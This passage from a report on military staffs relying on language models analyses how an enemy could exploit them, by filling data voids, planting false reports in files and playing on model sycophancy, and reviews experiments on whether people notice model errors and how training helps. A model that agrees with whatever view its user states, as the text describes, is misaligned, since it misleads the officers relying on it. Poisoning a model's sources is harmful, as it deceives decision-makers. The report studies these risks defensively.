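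Alyukov and colleagues' explanation is not very reassuring for military purposes. War produces data voids all the time. When fighting reaches a little-known village, the only web pages about it that day may be the enemy's. And if there was no crossing, a staff officer who asks "How many tanks did they lose at the crossing?" has asked a leading question.

### Which cues cost least to fake

An enemy who knows which features of an answer persuade a staff will try to produce those features, starting with the easiest. The table lists the six cues from the beginning of this report and what an enemy would have to do about each.

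| Cue | What the enemy has to do | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fluent doctrinal language | Nothing, because the model writes this way whatever it receives | None |
| Stated confidence | Give the model no reason for doubt | Very low |
| Citations and reasons | Get one false report into the files | Low to moderate |
| Agreement with the user's view | Find out what the user believes | Low if the user talks in public |
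| Agreement between reports | Repeat a claim online, or deceive several separate sensors | Very low or very high |
| Past success | Be truthful, or predictable, for months | High |

For the first two rows, the enemy doesn't have to imitate anything, because the model itself polishes a clumsy false report.

Agreement between reports can be easy or hard to fake. An enemy can produce a hundred web pages with little more effort than one. It is much harder to make an intercept, a radar track, a prisoner's account and a satellite picture agree, because the enemy needs real transmitters, dummies that hold up from every angle, and soldiers who know what to say. A staff that only counts agreeing reports gives both kinds of agreement the same weight. It can weigh them properly by asking how many separate things the enemy would have had to fake.

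An enemy needs time, and often has to give away true information, to build a record that others will trust. During the Second World War, the British had their double agent Juan Pujol, code-named Garbo, send the Germans a great deal of accurate information so that they would believe him when it mattered. On the night of the Normandy landings he even sent a real warning, timed to arrive too late to be useful. Egypt held maneuvers that ended peacefully for years, so Israeli analysts came to expect that outcome, and Egypt then attacked under cover of another exercise. Relying on a long record is therefore good protection against an enemy in a hurry, but it may not work well against one who has been preparing for years.

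The most trustworthy signs are those that would get in the way of the enemy's real plan if they were meant to deceive. Effort alone is a less exact measure, because an enemy may accept the effort of moving a real division north if the deception is worth it. But that division can't then cross in the south that night, whereas a radio truck in the northern wood leaves the whole division free to do so. An officer could ask a model which of the reports the enemy would have had trouble producing while preparing to attack somewhere else.

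Exercises may help an enemy learn what to fake. Large ones are hard to hide, and Eurasia Review warns that an adversary can observe the outward signs of a rehearsal such as NATO's STEADFAST DUEL 2026, which involved all 32 members and about 8,000 participants. Militaries also publish details of their AI trials, including the names of tools, the speed of the results and quotations from participants about why they came to trust the tools. As noted earlier, the published accounts haven't said which cues people used, so little has leaked so far. But the most common cues are easy to guess, and where a staff's tools run on commercial models, an enemy can study much the same models by paying for access.

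This makes the contest uneven. A cue loses its value once the enemy copies it, as the worked example of cue validity showed, and the staff has to learn a new one. The enemy finds out fairly quickly whether a trick worked by watching where the reserves go, while the staff may not find out for months.

### Could a model expose a deception?

A serious counterargument is that a model could make deception harder. Most deceptions leak some evidence, and a model can compare thousands of reports in the time a person needs to compare a dozen.

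Deception theory supports the reply up to a point. Under a rule named after R. V. Jones, who ran British scientific intelligence in the Second World War, deception gets harder as the target gains more channels of information, but more convincing as the deceiver controls more of those channels. Whether extra reports help therefore depends on where they come from. Another 500 web pages may help the enemy, but one report from a source the enemy can't influence may undo months of the enemy's work.

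In October 1973, Egypt controlled some of the evidence Israel saw, but not all of it. The pilgrimage lists, the released reservists and the fishermen on the canal were all under Egyptian control, and all pointed to an exercise. Egypt did not control the Soviet evacuation of families from Syria, which an Egyptian exercise would not explain. Israel had also learned that Egyptian soldiers had permission to break the Ramadan fast, and that Soviet equipment was leaving Egypt. A language model asked for every report that didn't fit an exercise could have put these on one page in seconds. Armies should not give up this advantage.

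It is less clear what the same model would have said if an officer had asked only whether war was coming. Its files would have held years of Israeli estimates calling war unlikely and accounts of earlier exercises that had ended without war, so most of the relevant passages would have supported the Concept. The wording of the request might have affected the answer more than the quality of the model did.

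The evacuation troubled Zeira, who by his own account had no clear explanation for it, but he kept to his theory. Noticing the evidence was therefore not the main difficulty. Calling up the reserves was costly, and the spring alert had seemed to prove the alarmists wrong. A model that raised the alarm in October would probably have raised it in May too, and by October some officers would have stopped listening to it.

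Military staffs have failed in the same way without software. In October 1950 Chinese troops attacked United Nations forces in Korea, then withdrew from sight. The Chinese commander, Peng Dehuai, wanted to look weak and draw the UN forces north. American units had captured Chinese soldiers who described their formations and plans in detail, but the reports lost most of their meaning as they were passed up to General MacArthur's headquarters, which expected no large intervention. UN forces kept advancing, and in late November the Chinese attacked again and drove them back past Seoul.

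A model might have passed those prisoners' statements up the chain of command unchanged, since it has no career to protect or general to please. But it might equally have reduced them to "some Chinese volunteers present," which is roughly what happened without a model. Models also tend to agree with the views their users express, so an officer who writes "confirm that the Chinese are withdrawing" may get a confirmation.

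A model seems likely to help against deception when its user asks it to find discrepancies, because the answer is a list of things to go and look at, such as the wood in the north. It is likely to do harm when the user asks for a conclusion and counts the citations, because that gives people a reason to stay where they are. It is unknown how often staffs under pressure would ask for discrepancies instead of a conclusion, and there seems to be no published experiment that gives the same deceptive file to staffs with and without a model and counts how many in each group detect the deception.

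## Do people notice when a model has left familiar ground?

People sometimes notice when a model is dealing with something unfamiliar, mostly when the case looks strange or the answer conflicts with their own opinion. They seem much less likely to notice when everything looks normal. This evidence comes from a few experiments, nearly all on members of the public, and two of the most relevant had conflicting results.

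What counts as noticing also matters. An officer who rejects more of a model's answers after a week of poor ones may have learned to spot the wrong answers, or may just have become warier of every answer. The officer will accept fewer wrong answers in either case, so that drop alone doesn't show which change occurred.

### Discrimination and distrust

Signal detection theory, which grew out of work on how well radar operators pick real targets out of noise, can separate the two. Suppose that each piece of advice strikes an officer as more or less convincing. Right advice is more convincing on average than wrong advice, but some wrong advice is very convincing, so the two bell curves overlap. The officer accepts anything above a certain threshold. The measure d' ("d-prime") is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, in standard deviations:

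d' = z(share of right advice accepted) − z(share of wrong advice accepted)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. Someone who can't tell right advice from wrong has a d' of 0. A more suspicious officer raises the threshold and accepts less advice, both right and wrong, but that alone doesn't change the curves, so d' stays the same.

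The table follows an invented trainee through two possible courses. A correct decision means accepting right advice or rejecting wrong advice.

| Trainee (invented) | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | d' | Correct decisions in 100 if the model is right 80 times | Correct decisions in 100 if the model is right 30 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90% | 60% | 1.03 | 80 | 55 |
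| After a course that mainly teaches distrust | 60% | 30% | 0.78 | 62 | 67 |
| After a course that teaches discrimination | 88% | 25% | 1.85 | 85 | 79 |

The distrust course halves the share of wrong advice the trainee accepts, but the trainee now also rejects 40% of the right advice and is slightly worse than before at telling the two apart. An evaluator who counted only the wrong advice accepted would still call the course a success.

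Distrust can still be better when the model is doing badly, as the last column shows. With these figures, the distrustful trainee makes more correct decisions than the untrained one whenever the model is right less than half the time. If acting on a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as rejecting a right one, distrust does less harm whenever the model is right less than 90% of the time. A staff that can't tell which answers are wrong may be right to distrust all of them in war, if it knows that conditions have changed.

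### Young defendants and short biographies

Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) provide the most direct evidence in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*. They trained simple programs on some kinds of case, then tested people on those kinds and others. In one task, participants read seven facts about a person under arrest, such as age and earlier arrests, and predicted whether that person would violate the terms of pretrial release. In another, they used similar facts to predict whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. In the third, they read a short biography from the web and said whether its subject was a psychologist, physician, surgeon, teacher or professor.

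To create unfamiliar cases, the researchers left some out of the programs' training data, namely defendants under 25 in the first task, defendants under 26 in the second, and biographies of fewer than 281 characters in the third. The programs' accuracy fell from 68% on familiar cases to 55% on unfamiliar ones in the first task, from about 66% to 56% in the second, and from 84% to 77% in the third.

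Each task had 1,296 participants, recruited from Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Each participant judged ten familiar and ten unfamiliar cases. Half the groups saw the program's prediction with every case. Others saw predictions only during practice, and one group never saw any.

In the two crime tasks, participants agreed with the program roughly ten percentage points less often about young defendants than about older ones. They also tended to agree with fewer of its wrong predictions. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that people are better at detecting a program's mistakes on unfamiliar ground.

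The participants may not have noticed anything about the program. Two parties who answer a yes-or-no question independently agree less often when both become less accurate. Unaided participants' accuracy also fell on young defendants in the first task, from 61% to 56%. If their guesses had been independent of the program's, agreement would have dropped from about 54% to 51% without anyone noticing anything.

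The group that never saw a prediction also matched the program's predictions less often on young defendants. These people had no way to judge the program, so the lower agreement must have come from their own opinions of young defendants. In the second task, only one of the three groups that saw predictions agreed with them clearly less on young defendants.

In the crime tasks, participants were poor at telling right predictions from wrong ones. On familiar cases, they agreed with wrong predictions about as often as right ones, or slightly more often (a d' of around zero). They did a little better on unfamiliar cases, but in each of the two tasks, only one of the three groups that saw predictions agreed with the right ones clearly more often than the wrong ones.

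The biographies gave almost the opposite result. Participants agreed with the program slightly more, by under four points, on the short biographies, where it was less accurate. They were much better at telling its right predictions from its wrong ones, typically agreeing with the right ones nearly 20 points more often. In some groups, this gap reached 30 to 40 points on the short biographies.

Liu and colleagues suggest that participants trusted their own reading of a long biography, sometimes enough to overrule a correct prediction, and turned to the program when the text was too short to make them confident. Unaided participants were more accurate on the short biographies (68%) than on the long ones (about 64%). If this explanation is correct, people felt less sure about the short biographies even though they judged them more accurately.

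The difference between the tasks matters for a headquarters because its staff asks both kinds of question. Clerical questions, like those the section chiefs at Fort Polk checked, resemble the biography task, in which anyone can look through the text for signs that its subject performs surgery. Questions about what the enemy will do next resemble the crime tasks, since nothing in a defendant's file settles whether he will be arrested again.

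Liu and colleagues also asked 15 people to think aloud while they worked. These participants tended to reject a prediction when the program's reasons contradicted their intuition. One thought drug offenses were minor, so he or she refused to believe that a drug charge made someone more likely to break the terms of release. This habit will catch some errors, but not when a model mistakes a new enemy tactic for a familiar one, because intuition also favors the familiar explanation.

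Explanations did not help much either. Some groups could change a detail, such as the defendant's age, and see whether the prediction changed. In the crime tasks, these participants rated the help as more useful than participants with fixed explanations did, but they accepted no fewer wrong predictions. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023) describes the results of such experiments as mixed across many fields.

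### Relying more on a worse model

Another experiment, in Chiang and Yin's *You'd Better Stop! Understanding Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models* (2021), reportedly found that people relied on a model more where it did worse. Lai, Carton and colleagues summarize the finding in one sentence in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022) and call it surprising.

This may be less surprising when compared with the biographies. An unfamiliar case can make people less confident in themselves as well as in the model, and they may then rely on whatever help is available. Their reliance on the model would rise or fall depending on which kind of confidence drops further. This explanation is an inference that neither experiment settles. If it is right, a staff facing a new tactic is badly placed, because officers who have never seen the tactic have no firm opinion to weigh against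 the model's advice.

Both experiments predate today's language models and used simple classifiers, which are programs that choose one of a few labels. A language model's answer comes with prose, which gives readers more to check but also more that can persuade them.

Both also concerned unfamiliar inputs, so they are much weaker evidence about the other kind of distribution shift, where a report looks ordinary but its meaning has changed.

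Lai and colleagues found some more encouraging evidence in their own experiment, in which 240 online workers acted as moderators of a web forum. The workers searched comments by keyword and wrote rules for when to trust a model to flag abusive ones. The model's flags were correct more often with these rules than without them, even when it had trained on a different kind of comment. In that unfamiliar case, though, simple keyword rules with no model did better still.

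So ordinary people can find the areas where a model is trustworthy, if they have time to explore and can judge its answers themselves. A moderator can tell whether a comment is abusive by reading it, but an officer can't tell from a report of bridging equipment whether the enemy will cross.

### Judging one answer by another

Classifiers do one job, but a staff may ask the same language model to format an order and to assess the enemy's intentions. Nobody can test the model on every kind of question beforehand, so people use the answers they have seen to guess how well it will answer other questions.

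In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected about 19,000 examples of people's guesses about how models would perform, across 79 tasks from two standard collections of test questions. The guesses followed patterns regular enough for software to predict, but they did not always match how the models performed. Where mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people chose to give them.

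This sounds odd, but invented figures show how it can happen. Suppose a staff has five kinds of question, all equally common. An older model gets 97% of the first kind right, 96% of the second, 80% of the third, 60% of the fourth and 50% of the fifth. Its blunders on the last three kinds are obvious, so the staff uses it only for the first two, and about 3.5% of the answers they act on are wrong.

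A newer model is better at all five kinds of question, getting 99%, 98%, 90%, 75% and 60% right. It does so well on the first two that the staff uses it for all five, and nearly 16% of the answers the staff acts on are now wrong. Whether the staff is worse off overall depends on how well it would have answered the other three kinds without the model.

It is reasonable to judge how well a person will do one task from how well they did another. An officer who can plan a river crossing can almost certainly read a march table, and one who is careful with unit names is probably careful about the enemy too. Language models break this pattern too often for the same inference to be safe.

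Current models fail less often than GPT-4, which is long out of date, but the harm still depends on whether people know where the remaining failures are. The examples came from test questions rather than staff work, so we don't know how large the effect would be in a headquarters. Still, an exercise, where staffs mostly check clerical details, is likely to encourage this kind of guess.

### How people react to errors they have seen

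A more recent experiment tested whether people change their behavior after watching an AI tool fail. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 American adults a tool drawing ten diagrams from written requests. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex.

Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams and earn 50 cents if it succeeded. The experimenters drew a price at random, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid it and used the tool. This gave participants no reason to bid more or less than they thought the chance was worth.

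Participants did respond to errors, bidding an average of 27 cents after one failure, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. If the tool had kept up the same record, the chance they were bidding on would have been worth 45, 35 and 25 cents, so bids fell by only six cents while the value fell by 20. The comparison is rough because participants had to write the new requests themselves and may have doubted their own skill. Still, it suggests that people can notice a large drop in accuracy and adjust to it much less than they should.

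The kind of failure made little difference to the bids. Average bids were 23 cents after failures on simple diagrams and 25 cents after failures on complex ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers had expected failures on simple diagrams to put people off more, because those failures are more surprising. Earlier studies had found that people rate a program's accuracy lower after it fails at something easy. Anthis and colleagues found a similar effect in a questionnaire about how useful participants expected AI to be. So people may notice a silly mistake and still use the tool about as much as before.

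Anthis and colleagues suggest that it matters how clearly people can see where a tool works and where it fails. People trust a calculator with arithmetic even though it can't hold a conversation, because its limits are obvious. A staff is unlikely to see a language model's limits as clearly in war, because where the model fails will depend partly on what the enemy does.

The participants also had better feedback than most staffs will get. They saw the result of all ten demonstrations and then a summary that included the share of errors. After that they saw no results until the experiment was over, so nobody could have noticed if the tool had become worse halfway through. The experiment therefore measures what people carry over from a period with good feedback to one without it, as a staff must when it goes from an exercise to a war, but it doesn't test whether they would detect a change from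 the little feedback that war provides.

### Noticing without catching the error

People may recognize that a model is on unfamiliar ground and still not correct what goes wrong there. The US Air Force Research Laboratory and its partners tested this with 130 online workers, who were not service members (Harris, Capiola and colleagues, 2025, *Investigating the Effects of Classification Model Error Type on Trust-relevant Criteria*).

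Participants had 18 seconds to check 15 animal pictures that a program had labeled, five of them wrongly. Half the participants saw the errors on cats and dogs, which the program had trained on. The others saw them on squirrels and other small animals that it had never learned to recognize. The display marked every error in both groups as low confidence.

A squirrel labeled as a cat is a very clear sign that a model has left familiar ground. Participants who saw such errors said they understood the program better, and they worked a little faster. But they corrected fewer errors, an average of 4.25 per round compared with 4.57 in the group that saw mislabeled cats and dogs. Harris and colleagues note that the difference is small and may be due to chance. They also suggest that people may have become complacent because the program had flagged every strange animal for them.

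With language models, people may also hesitate over an answer and then accept it. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarizes a study in which 77 people used a model to solve quizzes, summarize articles and plan trips. Researchers had planted plausible false information in the model's answers. Participants who relied on the model too much often copied whole paragraphs and didn't try to understand the task first. Some hesitated over false information but still accepted it, so they may have noticed that something was wrong without acting on it.

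When people don't know the answer themselves, a model's confident wording can lead them to rely on it. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), researchers gave bilingual participants some of the hardest geography questions from a trivia website so that they would depend on the model. Participants relied on confidently worded answers between 55% and 79% of the time, depending on the language. A military staff facing a new enemy tactic is in a similar position, because none of its members knows the answer yet.

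No published experiment seems to have tested whether military staff notice that a language model has left familiar ground. Expertise should help when it gives officers an independent opinion that is still right, as it may have for the analysts who caught the false report about the Chinese ship. It helps less when the experts share the model's mistake, as Israeli tank crews would have in October 1973 if they had asked a model about the Sagger.

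### Which signs people see and which they miss

The table lists what a staff would probably notice. All of it extends results from online volunteers to military staffs, and two of the rows have no direct experimental support.

| Sign | Example | Would a staff notice? | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A strange input | A drone trailing a fiber | Probably, if someone sees the drone or its picture | Inference from the animal pictures |
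| An absurd answer | A march route across a lake | Probably, but the staff may go on using the model as before | Detection is inference; the diagram experiment supports continued use |
| A clash with the user's opinion | The model expects a retreat and the officer expects an attack | Usually, whether or not the model is wrong | The crime tasks and the people who thought aloud |
| More frequent errors | Three wrong answers this week instead of one | Partly, if the staff learns the results | The diagram experiment |
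| An ordinary report with a new meaning | Bridging equipment parked as a decoy | Probably not | Inference; none of these experiments tested it |

A language model can make the first of these signs harder to see. The people in the animal experiment looked directly at the squirrels, but an officer often reads only a model's summary, which may leave out the unusual detail.

The last row is the most worrying because nothing in the report would prompt anyone to check it. An officer also has little reason to look for evidence elsewhere while the model's answer agrees with the report, the doctrine manual and the officer's existing view.

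## Can people be taught to notice?

Training could prompt officers to check a report that looks ordinary. They could learn the errors a model is known to make, such as travel times that are too short, and learn to recognize when a situation is unlike anything they have practiced, even if the model's answer sounds routine. When a report is convincing, they could also learn to ask what else they would expect to see if the enemy had planted it.

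People can learn to spot known errors, at least in cases like those they practiced on. Experiments with pilots suggest that practice can also help people cope with situations they did not rehearse, though nobody seems to have run a comparable experiment with a military staff and a language model. The evidence on deception is the weakest, and some of it is discouraging.

In all three cases, a good course has to improve officers' ability to tell right advice from wrong (measured by d'), not just make them more suspicious.

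### Teaching the errors a model is known to make

MIT News' *Automated system teaches users when to collaborate with an AI assistant* describes software that researchers at MIT and the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab built to work out what users of an AI model need to learn. The software starts with records of people doing a task with the model's help, such as judging whether a blurry photograph contains a traffic light. It groups similar photographs and looks for groups in which people followed the model when it was wrong or ignored it when it was right. A language model then writes a rule for each group, such as "ignore AI when it is a highway during the night."

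The trainee practices on photographs from each group and can answer yes, answer no or use the model's prediction. After a mistake, the trainee sees the right answer and how well people and the model usually do on such photographs. The software repeats the missed examples at the end.

This practice made people about 5% more accurate at finding traffic lights, without slowing them down. Another group, which received recommendations about when to trust the model but no practice, did worse and took longer. A staff that only hands out a card listing a chatbot's weaknesses may therefore get little benefit.

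The training helped less when people used ChatGPT to answer multiple-choice questions on many subjects. The researchers think that ChatGPT's explanations already conveyed whether to trust each answer. The errors may also have had less in common. A trainee can easily recognize a highway at night, but a model's wrong answers about biology and philosophy may share no visible feature to learn.

In *Explicit Rule Learning*, Linja (2023) ran five studies of a training method that needs no special software. The trainee gets a card with a rule about how an AI system behaves, examples of the rule, the conditions that change the result, and how often the rule holds. The trainee then answers practice questions and gets immediate feedback. Four of the studies used a program that reads handwritten digits. The fifth used Tesla's Full Self-Driving software, and participants who had learned with the cards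 were better at predicting what the car would do.

Linja argues that learners given only examples must find the pattern themselves and may find the wrong one. That seems right, and it applies to an officer who has watched a model succeed for two weeks. But predicting what a system will do is different from deciding whether to rely on it. An officer might correctly predict that a model will treat silence on the drone control frequencies as a sign of safety, but not know that silence no longer indicates safety.

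Neither MIT News nor Linja's description of the method gives results for people using a model's advice on a kind of case missing from their training. The MIT method would have trouble with such cases because it finds its rules in records of past mistakes, and there are no records on the first day of a new enemy tactic. The researchers name a shortage of data as the method's biggest limitation.

Known errors are still worth teaching. A new officer could probably learn in an afternoon to look for the clerical errors that the section chiefs at Fort Polk caught. The difficulty is that this skill may catch a much smaller share of errors in war. Suppose a trained officer catches three-quarters of the errors of known kinds and none of the others:

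| Invented figures | Wrong answers | Of known kinds | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exercise | 10 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| War | 40 | 8 | 6 | 34 |

The officer is as skilled in the war as in the exercise and finds the same number of errors, but misses 34 instead of 4. Nothing about the work would suggest that the number missed has risen.

The rules also go out of date when developers change the model. Hussein Mozannar, who led the MIT research, said training has to evolve because both the models and people's views of them keep changing. Somebody therefore has to retest a staff's rules after every update and remove the ones that no longer hold.

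### Explaining failure and practicing on it

A course could also teach the general reason models fail outside their training data, so that officers can apply it to cases nobody has cataloged. Chiang and Yin (2022) studied this kind of teaching in *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance*. Their tutorials reportedly helped people who were already good at the task and made little difference to the rest. If that is typical, the teaching would mainly help officers who can already judge the case themselves, and there may be none when a tactic first appears.

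Practice at finding a model's errors seems likely to work better than a lecture. *To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024) tested such practice with 234 online participants, who judged whether hotel reviews came from real guests or from people who had never stayed at the hotel. A program advised them on each review and highlighted the words that had most influenced its advice. The advice was right on eight in ten reviews.

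Everyone judged ten reviews, worked through eight more, then judged another ten. Three of the four groups used the middle eight to practice "debugging" the program. They corrected its highlights, said whether its advice was right, and then learned the answer and what they had missed. The fourth group judged the same eight reviews in the ordinary way, without feedback.

The three groups that practiced got slightly worse, with accuracy falling from 67% to 63%. When their first answer was wrong and the program was right, they switched to its answer 30% of the time, down from 38%. When they were right and the program was wrong, they kept their answer 61% of the time, down from 64%.

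The averages that He and colleagues give imply that participants accepted about 72% of the right advice before the practice and 68% afterward, and about 53% of the wrong advice before and 58% afterward. The practice was meant to raise d', but these figures imply that it fell from about 0.5 to 0.3. The averages are rounded, so the exact size of the fall is uncertain.

The practice may not have caused the decline, however. When He and colleagues compared all four groups, including the one without practice, they found no significant difference. Sessions lasted 51 minutes on average, and people may have been tired by the last ten reviews.

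He and colleagues suspect that seeing the program's weaknesses early made people rely on it too little. The program was wrong on half of the practice reviews, compared with a fifth of the others, so the practice could have made it seem much less accurate than it was. But participants estimated that it was right about six times in ten both before and after the practice.

Participants would have scored 80% if they had accepted all the advice, well above what they managed, so relying on it less could easily have lowered their scores. The reviews after the practice came from the same collection as those before it, and the program was equally accurate on both, so the experiment didn't show how people would have done with unfamiliar material.

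### Telling people to be skeptical

The simplest training is to tell people to be careful. Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, tested such an instruction in four small experiments at Paderborn University and online, with 131 participants in all. In two experiments, people sorted geometric shapes into two types. In the other two, they judged whether pictures were real or made by AI. Participants first did the task alone, then repeated it at least a day later with advice that supposedly came from an AI.

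The advice was right about 90% of the time for the first 72 pictures. Over the next 72, its accuracy dropped in steps to 75%, 60% and 45%, then returned to 90% for the last 72. The pictures came in random order from one set, so nothing about them showed that the advice had become worse. In that respect, the experiment resembles a war in which reports look ordinary but the right answers have changed.

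Before the task, the researchers told all participants that the AI was good at it but could make mistakes. They also told half the participants that some errors might be obvious to a human, that intuition was a useful guide to the other errors, and that they should stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI.

The abstract says that the skeptical instruction worsened performance, but the results show hardly any difference:

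| Group | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | d' for accepting advice (calculated from these figures) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptical instruction | 85% | 44% | 1.2 |
| Neutral instruction | 86% | 46% | 1.2 |

Peters and Scharlau also compared how much the advice improved each person's sorting of the pictures. The skeptical group gained slightly less from right advice, and the instruction did not clearly protect it from wrong advice. One of the four experiments showed a benefit from the instruction, and the other three showed no effect or a slight tendency in the other direction.

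Participants noticed that the advice had become less accurate. Their trust ratings stayed about the same when its accuracy first fell to 75%, but dropped after it reached 60% and then 45%. When the advice recovered, their ratings stayed down but their performance returned to its earlier level, which suggests that they used the advice much as they had at the start. People who bid to use a faulty diagram tool after seeing it fail showed a similar gap between noticing and acting.

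One sentence of instruction before a task is weak training, and the participants had only a small bonus at stake. Peters and Scharlau compare their instruction to the disclaimers that chatbots display. They cite another experiment in which a disclaimer that stayed on the screen reduced over-reliance, so repeating the warning may help. Still, showing a staff a slide that says "AI can make mistakes" at the start of an exercise probably won't do much.

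### Pilots and unannounced emergencies

Airlines have trained people to handle rare failures of complicated machines for much longer than armies have trained people to use chatbots. Pilots regularly practice emergencies in simulators, and they often know in advance which ones they will face.

Casner, Geven and Williams (2013), in *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events*, tested whether this practice works when the emergency is a surprise. They gave 18 airline pilots three events that pilots have to rehearse regularly: an aerodynamic stall (in which the wings lose lift), a sudden change of wind near the ground, and an engine failure during takeoff. Each pilot faced the events both as they usually occur in training and in a less predictable form.

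The pilots responded correctly and much alike when the emergencies came in their usual form. When the same emergencies came unexpectedly, their responses were less appropriate and varied widely, even though the pilots were experienced and had practiced these emergencies many times. They had learned what to do once they knew which emergency they faced, but their training had given them little practice at identifying it.

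A staff can make the same mistake with deception. If the training schedule lists deception for Thursday, officers will practice responding to a false report but not recognizing one. They will also be suspicious of every strange report that day, which will make them seem better at recognizing false ones than they are.

Landman, van Oorschot and colleagues (2018) tested a remedy in *Training Pilots for Unexpected Events*. They trained two groups of ten pilots in a simulator, using an aircraft model that was largely new to them. Both groups practiced the same control failures, one in a predictable way with little variation and the other in varied, unpredictable conditions. Every pilot then had to apply what they had learned in a surprise scenario.

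The pilots whose training was unpredictable understood and handled the problem better. The groups did about equally well in two control tests, which were included to check whether one group was simply more used to surprises or more familiar with the controls. This is the best evidence here that people can apply a skill from training in a situation they did not rehearse.

During training, however, the group with varied practice took longer to identify the failures. An observer who judged the two courses by speed would have picked the worse one. This should worry anyone who runs AI exercises, because published accounts of those exercises report speed more than almost anything else.

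Twenty pilots are a small sample. A pilot who moves the rudder also learns something within a second or two, while a staff officer testing a guess about the enemy rarely learns anything that quickly.

### Training that encourages mistakes

A larger body of research, mostly on learning to use computer programs, supports the same idea. In error management training, instructors tell learners to explore and to expect mistakes, and present each mistake as something to learn from. The usual alternative is to give learners steps designed to keep mistakes to a minimum.

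Keith and Frese (2008), in *Effectiveness of Error Management Training*, combined 24 studies with 2,183 participants and found an overall benefit of 0.44, measured with Cohen's d. Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' average scores in standard deviations, and is a different measure from d'.

The benefit was much larger on tasks that differed from the training. On similar tasks it was only 0.20 standard deviations, so the average person trained this way did better than about 58% of the comparison group. On tasks with a different structure, which required learners to adapt what they knew, it was 0.80, or better than about 79%. Testing people only on tasks that closely resembled the course would have missed most of the benefit. This kind of training is therefore well worth doing when the job will differ from the course, but barely worth the trouble otherwise.

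The difference between 0.20 and 0.80 matters for preparing for an unfamiliar enemy, but people learn more easily from their own mistakes than from a model's. Someone who chooses the wrong command in a spreadsheet sees the wrong thing happen, while someone who accepts a wrong assessment from a model may see no sign of the error. Encouraging officers to explore what a model gets wrong will therefore teach them little unless somebody who knows the answers tells them which outputs were wrong. Exercises can supply those answers, and a later section discusses drills with planted errors.

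### The crystal ball

The most relevant work with military officers predates language models by decades. In 1988 the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. The US Navy then funded a long research program on decisions under stress. As part of that program, the psychologists Marvin Cohen and Jared Freeman developed critical-thinking training for naval officers.

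Officers learned to treat an assessment as a story. If an unknown aircraft is flying toward the ship and doesn't answer the radio, the story might be that it's about to attack. The officer works out what else should be true if the story is right, looks for evidence that conflicts with it, and identifies the assumptions needed to explain each conflict. One conflict may be easy to explain, but a story that needs five separate assumptions is doubtful. The officer also plans for the possibility that the story is wrong.

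When an officer gets stuck during the training, the instructor says that an infallible crystal ball has shown the assessment to be false, and asks the officer to explain how that could be, given the same evidence. Most people can then produce an explanation, even if they had thought there wasn't one.

The crystal-ball exercise could be used on a model's answer. In the convoy example, the model wrote that the drone threat was low because nobody had heard any signals. The exercise would have an officer assume that the threat is high and explain why. Something must then have burned two trucks without using radio, which nearly describes a fiber-optic drone, even if the officer has never heard of one. The officer doesn't need to know why models fail, or even to suspect the model in particular.

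Cohen and Freeman's tests with naval officers were promising. Trained officers noticed more evidence that conflicted with their assessments and thought of more alternative explanations, and their conclusions tended to move closer to an expert's. The last result matters most, because people who had only become more suspicious could also list more objections.

The tests were small, and the people who designed the training also ran them. An expert might misread a new tactic too, so an expert's opinion is not ground truth.

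Officers can't do this with every answer, so the training also taught them to stop and think when there is time, when a mistake would have serious consequences, and when something about the situation is unusual or doubtful. The first two conditions are easy to judge, but the third is unreliable because an answer that wrongly describes a new tactic as an old one makes the situation seem ordinary. For important decisions, it would be safer to use the crystal ball whenever there is time, even if nothing seems wrong.

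### Teaching people to suspect deception

Phishing emails, which trick people into giving away passwords or opening harmful files, are probably the deception that organizations train for most. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the largest trials of this training, run at UC San Diego Health. The researchers sent ten simulated phishing campaigns to more than 19,500 employees over eight months. In most of the trial's groups, employees who clicked on a bad link went straight to a short lesson.

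The employees who received this training fell for the emails only 1.7 percentage points less often than untrained employees. How recently someone had completed the annual security course made no measurable difference.

The choice of bait mattered far more. Fewer than 2% of recipients clicked on a fake request to update an email password, but about 31% clicked on a fake notice about vacation policy. People had presumably heard many warnings about password emails and few about vacation notices. An enemy who knows what a staff has learned to distrust can likewise choose a different deception.

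The training was minimal, and most people closed the lesson within a minute. A week-long course for intelligence officers could well work better. The trial also counted only failures on bad emails, so it couldn't show whether the training made employees ignore real ones too.

Something similar appears to have happened with games meant to teach people to spot fake news. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) reanalyzed several experiments on these games using signal detection theory. They concluded that the games mostly made players more inclined to call any headline false, including true ones, and did not make them better at telling true from false.

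Intelligence agencies have a more demanding technique called analysis of competing hypotheses. Richards Heuer, a CIA officer, designed it to counter people's habit of collecting evidence for what they already believe. The analyst lists all the plausible explanations across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, then marks whether each piece of evidence is consistent with each explanation. The analyst then favors the explanation with the least evidence against it, rather than the one with the most evidence for it.

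In *The "Analysis of Competing Hypotheses" in Intelligence Analysis*, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) gave 50 working intelligence analysts a problem with a known probability for each answer. They randomly assigned some of the analysts to use the analysis of competing hypotheses. Those analysts didn't follow all the steps. The evidence that the technique reduced bias was mixed, and it may have made their judgments less consistent and less accurate.

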